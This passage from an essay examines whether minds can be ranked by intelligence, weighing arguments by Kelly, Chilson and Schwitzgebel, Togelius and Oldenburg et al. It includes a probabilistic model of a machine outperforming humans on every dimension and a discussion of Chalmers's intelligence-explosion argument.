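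Part of this gap comes from what humans can do collectively. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that human intelligence put people on the moon, but nobody could have got there alone. A lone human in a forest without tools or teachers would have a much smaller advantage over a chimpanzee. A machine that is to us as we are to chimpanzees might therefore have to outdo large groups of people working together, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares require of a superintelligence.

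Kelly's argument applies to animals as much as to machines. If the many dimensions of intelligence made "smarter" meaningless, calling a human smarter than a squirrel would be meaningless too. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* says that this position isn't very reassuring. If a machine could consistently get its way against human opposition, calling its thinking different instead of superior would not make us safer.

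### No neutral weighting

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, offer a more careful version of Kelly's case in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and they argue that any way of sorting, counting and weighting them will be arbitrary.

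To measure intelligence with a single number, a researcher would have to divide thinking into types of task, weight each type, measure how well a system does on each and combine the results. One model might score a system at 3.56, but there would always be another, about equally plausible, that gave a very different figure. The researcher would have to decide, for instance, whether to include vision. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes an enormous amount of processing, so leaving vision out would exclude much of what human brains do. If it is included, nobody can say how much weight it should get relative to verbal puzzles.

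They also argue that the usual comparisons favour our own species. Humans can't detect electric fields in water, talk to dolphins by echolocation or dodge softballs while hovering in the air. Calling a language model stupid because its server can't run in the desert without power would be as unfair as a dolphin judging us by how we manage in the sea.

This is a strong argument against any exact score and any sharp line where human-level intelligence begins, but a much weaker one against rough comparisons. If a machine scores far above people under both Model X and Model Y, it doesn't matter that the two scores differ. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make such a rough comparison themselves when they call chess programs and self-driving cars narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". By the same standard, a machine is more intelligent than humans if it scores higher than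 they do on almost any plausible measure of intelligence.

They could reply that we find measures plausible when they reward what humans care about. That is true, but people who ask whether machines will outdo us usually want to know about science, business, politics and war, not hovering. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that general intelligence is always relative to "the range of goals and environments of interest". Bostrom's definition is relative in the same way, because it refers to "domains of interest". Being relative doesn't make a comparison worse if we specify the range.

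Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that machines and people will fail at different things because they are built differently. Researchers can make an image classifier misidentify a photograph by altering it in ways people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study which found that such classifiers responded consistently to image features that humans can't see. People have weaknesses of their own, such as susceptibility to optical illusions. As long as the two designs differ, they think, people will probably continue to outperform machines at some things, so a machine that surpasses us in virtually everything is unlikely. They call minds with such unfamiliar mixtures of ability "strange intelligence".

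Chilson and Schwitzgebel are probably right that some human strengths would remain, at least on a long enough list. But we can't infer from their prediction how large or important those strengths would be. Humans are prone to optical illusions and have still outdone every other animal. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn critics not to treat one bizarre mistake as proof that a machine lacks general intelligence. Similarly, one surviving human skill wouldn't prove that a machine isn't ahead of us.

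*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on the alien minds of language models, notes that a radically non-human intelligence can still be compared with humans in reasoning, planning, learning and scientific ability.

### Arrows that point in different directions

The AI researcher Julian Togelius thinks that asking whether humans or machines are more intelligent is actively harmful. In *Complementary Intelligence* (2026), he answers the question of when machines will surpass human intelligence by saying that they did so long ago, many times, and never will. He compares each kind of intelligence to a vector, an arrow with a direction and a length. The direction stands for the mixture of abilities, and the length for how much of that mixture a mind has. The vectors for chess programs, language models and humans all point in different directions.

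He draws this lesson from the history of the field. Researchers kept choosing a task that people do by thinking, such as chess, and built a program that did it in some other way. The program could do little else that people can, so they chose another task and began again. If they had expected intelligence to be a single quantity, each success would have misled them about what else the program could do. People still risk being misled in this way whenever they infer from a model's score in mathematics how good its judgement will be.

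His "never will" is harder to defend. He reasons that a machine's arrow will always point in a different direction from ours, but a different direction doesn't prevent a machine from being ahead in every respect. Suppose there are only two abilities:

| | Language | Spatial reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 8 | 6 |
| Machine A | 30 | 2 |
| Machine B | 30 | 7 |

Both machines have a very different mixture of abilities from the person's, with far more language than spatial reasoning. Machine A is better than the person at one ability and worse at the other. Machine B is better at both, although its arrow still points in a different direction from the person's. "Never" would follow only if surpassing people meant having more of exactly the human mixture, which almost nobody means.

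Togelius writes that we don't want AI that has all our capabilities and is better at all of them, because we want to matter. He seems to accept that the idea of such a machine makes sense, but he would rather see researchers build machines for work that people can't or won't do, such as interpreting the reflections of WiFi signals. One can agree with him about what to build and still think that a machine better than us at everything is possible.

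### Realists and pluralists

Much of this disagreement comes from underlying views about what intelligence is. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) describe two such views that researchers often hold without stating them.

| | Realists | Pluralists |
|---|---|---|
| What intelligence is | one universal process that all intelligent systems carry out, some better than others | many processes, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment |
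| Ranking different minds | possible | impossible or meaningless |
| Why AI models fail at some tasks | engineers haven't fixed the problem yet | the models work in a fundamentally different way from people |
| Main worry about AI | superintelligence | harm in particular fields, such as bias in criminal justice |

The two groups can disagree about what the same results mean. When GPT-4 did well in many fields, some researchers described it as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence. Sceptics had long compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

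Pluralists point to the desert ant, whose method of finding its way home would fail in a forest, where an animal that uses landmarks would do better. Realists reply that both animals solve the same problem, planning a route, in different ways. Pluralists answer that "planning a route" is our description, and that an ant and a person in different surroundings don't share a problem.

People and AI systems often face the same problems. A human and a machine can bid for the same contract, play the same game or try to prove the same theorem, and we can then see which succeeds. Ants and people may share too few problems to be ranked this way.

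Oldenburg and colleagues also recognize that pluralism can make the word "intelligence" meaningless. If we judge every creature only by how well it copes in its own surroundings, any species that has survived counts as intelligent. They suggest that pluralists might do better to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous one agent is to another. But a pluralist who asks this is again comparing agents, in much the same way as people who worry about superintelligence.

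Oldenburg and colleagues allow for mixed positions, and we need one to answer whether minds can be ranked. We can say that one car is faster than another without believing that all engines work the same way. Similarly, someone can hold that intelligence consists of many unrelated processes and still compare what minds achieve. Oldenburg and colleagues class Legg and Hutter as realists because their formula adds up results from very different environments. But the formula does not depend on what happens inside the agent, so a pluralist about mental processes could use it if they accepted how it weights those environments.

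### What "much" adds

Most of these objections are strongest when two minds are close. The word "much" changes the picture, and a simple model shows how.

Suppose we compare a machine with a person on ten independent dimensions, where a negative lead for the machine means the person wins. If the machine's leads follow a bell curve with an average one standard deviation above zero, it has an 84 per cent chance of winning any given dimension. Its chance of winning all ten is 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 18 per cent.

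| Average lead | Chance of winning one dimension | Chance of winning all 10 | Chance of winning all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | almost none |
| 1 | 84% | 18% | almost none |
| 2 | 98% | 79% | 10% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% | 87% |

A machine that is somewhat better than a person overall will therefore usually still be worse on at least one dimension. But even if Kelly is right that intelligence has many separate dimensions, a much better machine may be ahead on all of them.

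Several of the model's assumptions could be wrong, including that the machine has the same average lead on every dimension. If the machine trails by 2 standard deviations on average on one dimension and leads by 3 on the other nine, its chance of winning all ten drops from 99 per cent to about 2 per cent. GPT-5's zero for storing memories was a gap of this sort. Such gaps come from a machine's design and don't close just because the machine improves at other things.

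The leads may also be correlated, so that a machine that does unusually well on one dimension tends to do so on the others. This makes dominance more likely. With an average lead of 1 and correlations of 0.5 between the leads, the chance of leading on all ten dimensions rises from 18 to about 46 per cent. But a bell curve makes extreme results rare, and if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about strange intelligence, a machine may fail badly at odd tasks more often than the curve predicts.

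The result also depends on the number of dimensions. With 10,000 independent dimensions, a machine with an average lead of 3 would almost certainly lose on at least one, while a machine with a lead of 4.5 would have about a 97 per cent chance of winning on all of them. Nobody knows the right number of dimensions or has measured such a lead for any machine over people, so these figures illustrate a pattern rather than predict results.

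A large lead also helps a machine that doesn't dominate. Suppose it trails by 1 point on one dimension and leads by a uniform margin on all the others, and that a point is worth the same everywhere. If its lead is 1 point, it loses overall only when the dimension it trails on carries more than half the total weight. If its lead is 3 points, that dimension must carry more than three-quarters of the weight, and if its lead is 9 points, more than nine-tenths. Someone could still choose such weights, but only by treating the one thing people do better as more important than everything else together. That may be reasonable for some purposes. For example, a family looking for someone to care for a frail grandfather might reject a brilliant machine that can't lift him out of bed.

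### What an intelligence explosion needs

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that some predictions of an intelligence explosion depend on a single scale of intelligence. Such a prediction might plot intelligence against time as an exponential curve. If minds can't be ordered from less to more intelligent, the curve doesn't show the growth of intelligence.

A ranking alone can't show that intelligence is growing exponentially. Suppose five generations of machines score 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 on some test. If we instead record how many times the original score has doubled, they score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ranking is the same, but the growth is now steady. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers accepts that if his own argument for an intelligence explosion works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithm. He therefore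 restricts the argument to measures that match our intuitions about what counts as far more intelligent.

Kelly wrote in 2017 that there was no evidence of exponential growth in intelligence on any measure. When he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil replied that exponential improvements in computing and algorithms raise AI by one level at a time. Kelly took this to mean that the effort grows exponentially while the results don't. At least one measure of results now grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, the length of task that the best models can complete, doubled roughly eight times in the three years after GPT-4. It has a real unit, minutes, but it measures task length, and nobody has shown that a task twice as long requires twice the intelligence.

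Good didn't mention exponential growth in his original argument, which requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Alexander illustrates the idea with a box of steroids whose lid is so tight that only a very strong person can open it. That person can then take the steroids and become even stronger. This would be a small "strength explosion", and nobody needs a perfect measure of strength to understand it.

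Chalmers states the argument for an intelligence explosion without relying on the word "intelligence". He uses a capacity he calls G, which could be programming skill. People must be able to build a system with more G than they have, and a system with more G must be able to build systems with proportionately more G. If each generation has 10 per cent more G than the one before, the 49th will have more than a hundred times as much as we do.

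G could grow like this without anything else changing, so Chalmers adds a second capacity, H, which stands for whatever we care about, such as skill at science. H can grow more slowly than G, as long as a high enough level of G brings any given level of H. The link can even be indirect. For example, a machine that was very good at design but very bad at negotiating could set off an explosion in negotiating skill by building a good negotiator.

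This answers Kelly's objection about dimensions, because Chalmers only has to compare systems in G and H, not overall. The argument could still fail in other ways. Growth in G might slow down. If the first generation gains 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, G levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. H might not rise with G, and Chalmers doubts, for example, that better designers would be happier. People or machines might also decide not to build the next generation, which he thinks is the likeliest obstacle. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the assumptions about growth lack support and that Chalmers's defence doesn't overcome the case for scepticism. *Can Intelligence Explode?* objects that Chalmers didn't discuss what it could mean for intelligence to explode.

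Humans might also already be at or near the maximum possible intelligence, a possibility Kelly raises. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the limit so recently. The limits on human brains also look specific to animals. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* mentions that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal and that brains use a lot of energy for an animal of our size. Birth doesn't limit the size of a machine in a data centre, and the machine can draw far more power than a body can supply.

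Kelly's best argument against an intelligence explosion is that thinking alone doesn't bring progress. He calls the belief that it does "thinkism". This argument doesn't depend on intelligence having many dimensions. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and inventing new kinds of mind also takes experiments, data, and trial and error. A machine with excellent ideas for its successor would still have to train test versions and wait for the results. Choosing better experiments could shorten the delay but not remove it.

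Skill at designing AI has several parts. The AI agents that wrote the two rejected research papers were good at engineering but misjudged what their results were worth. A thousand copies of such an agent could run far more experiments than a human team and still keep choosing the wrong ones. For G to grow as Chalmers describes, AI would have to get better at every part of the work that people can't do for it.
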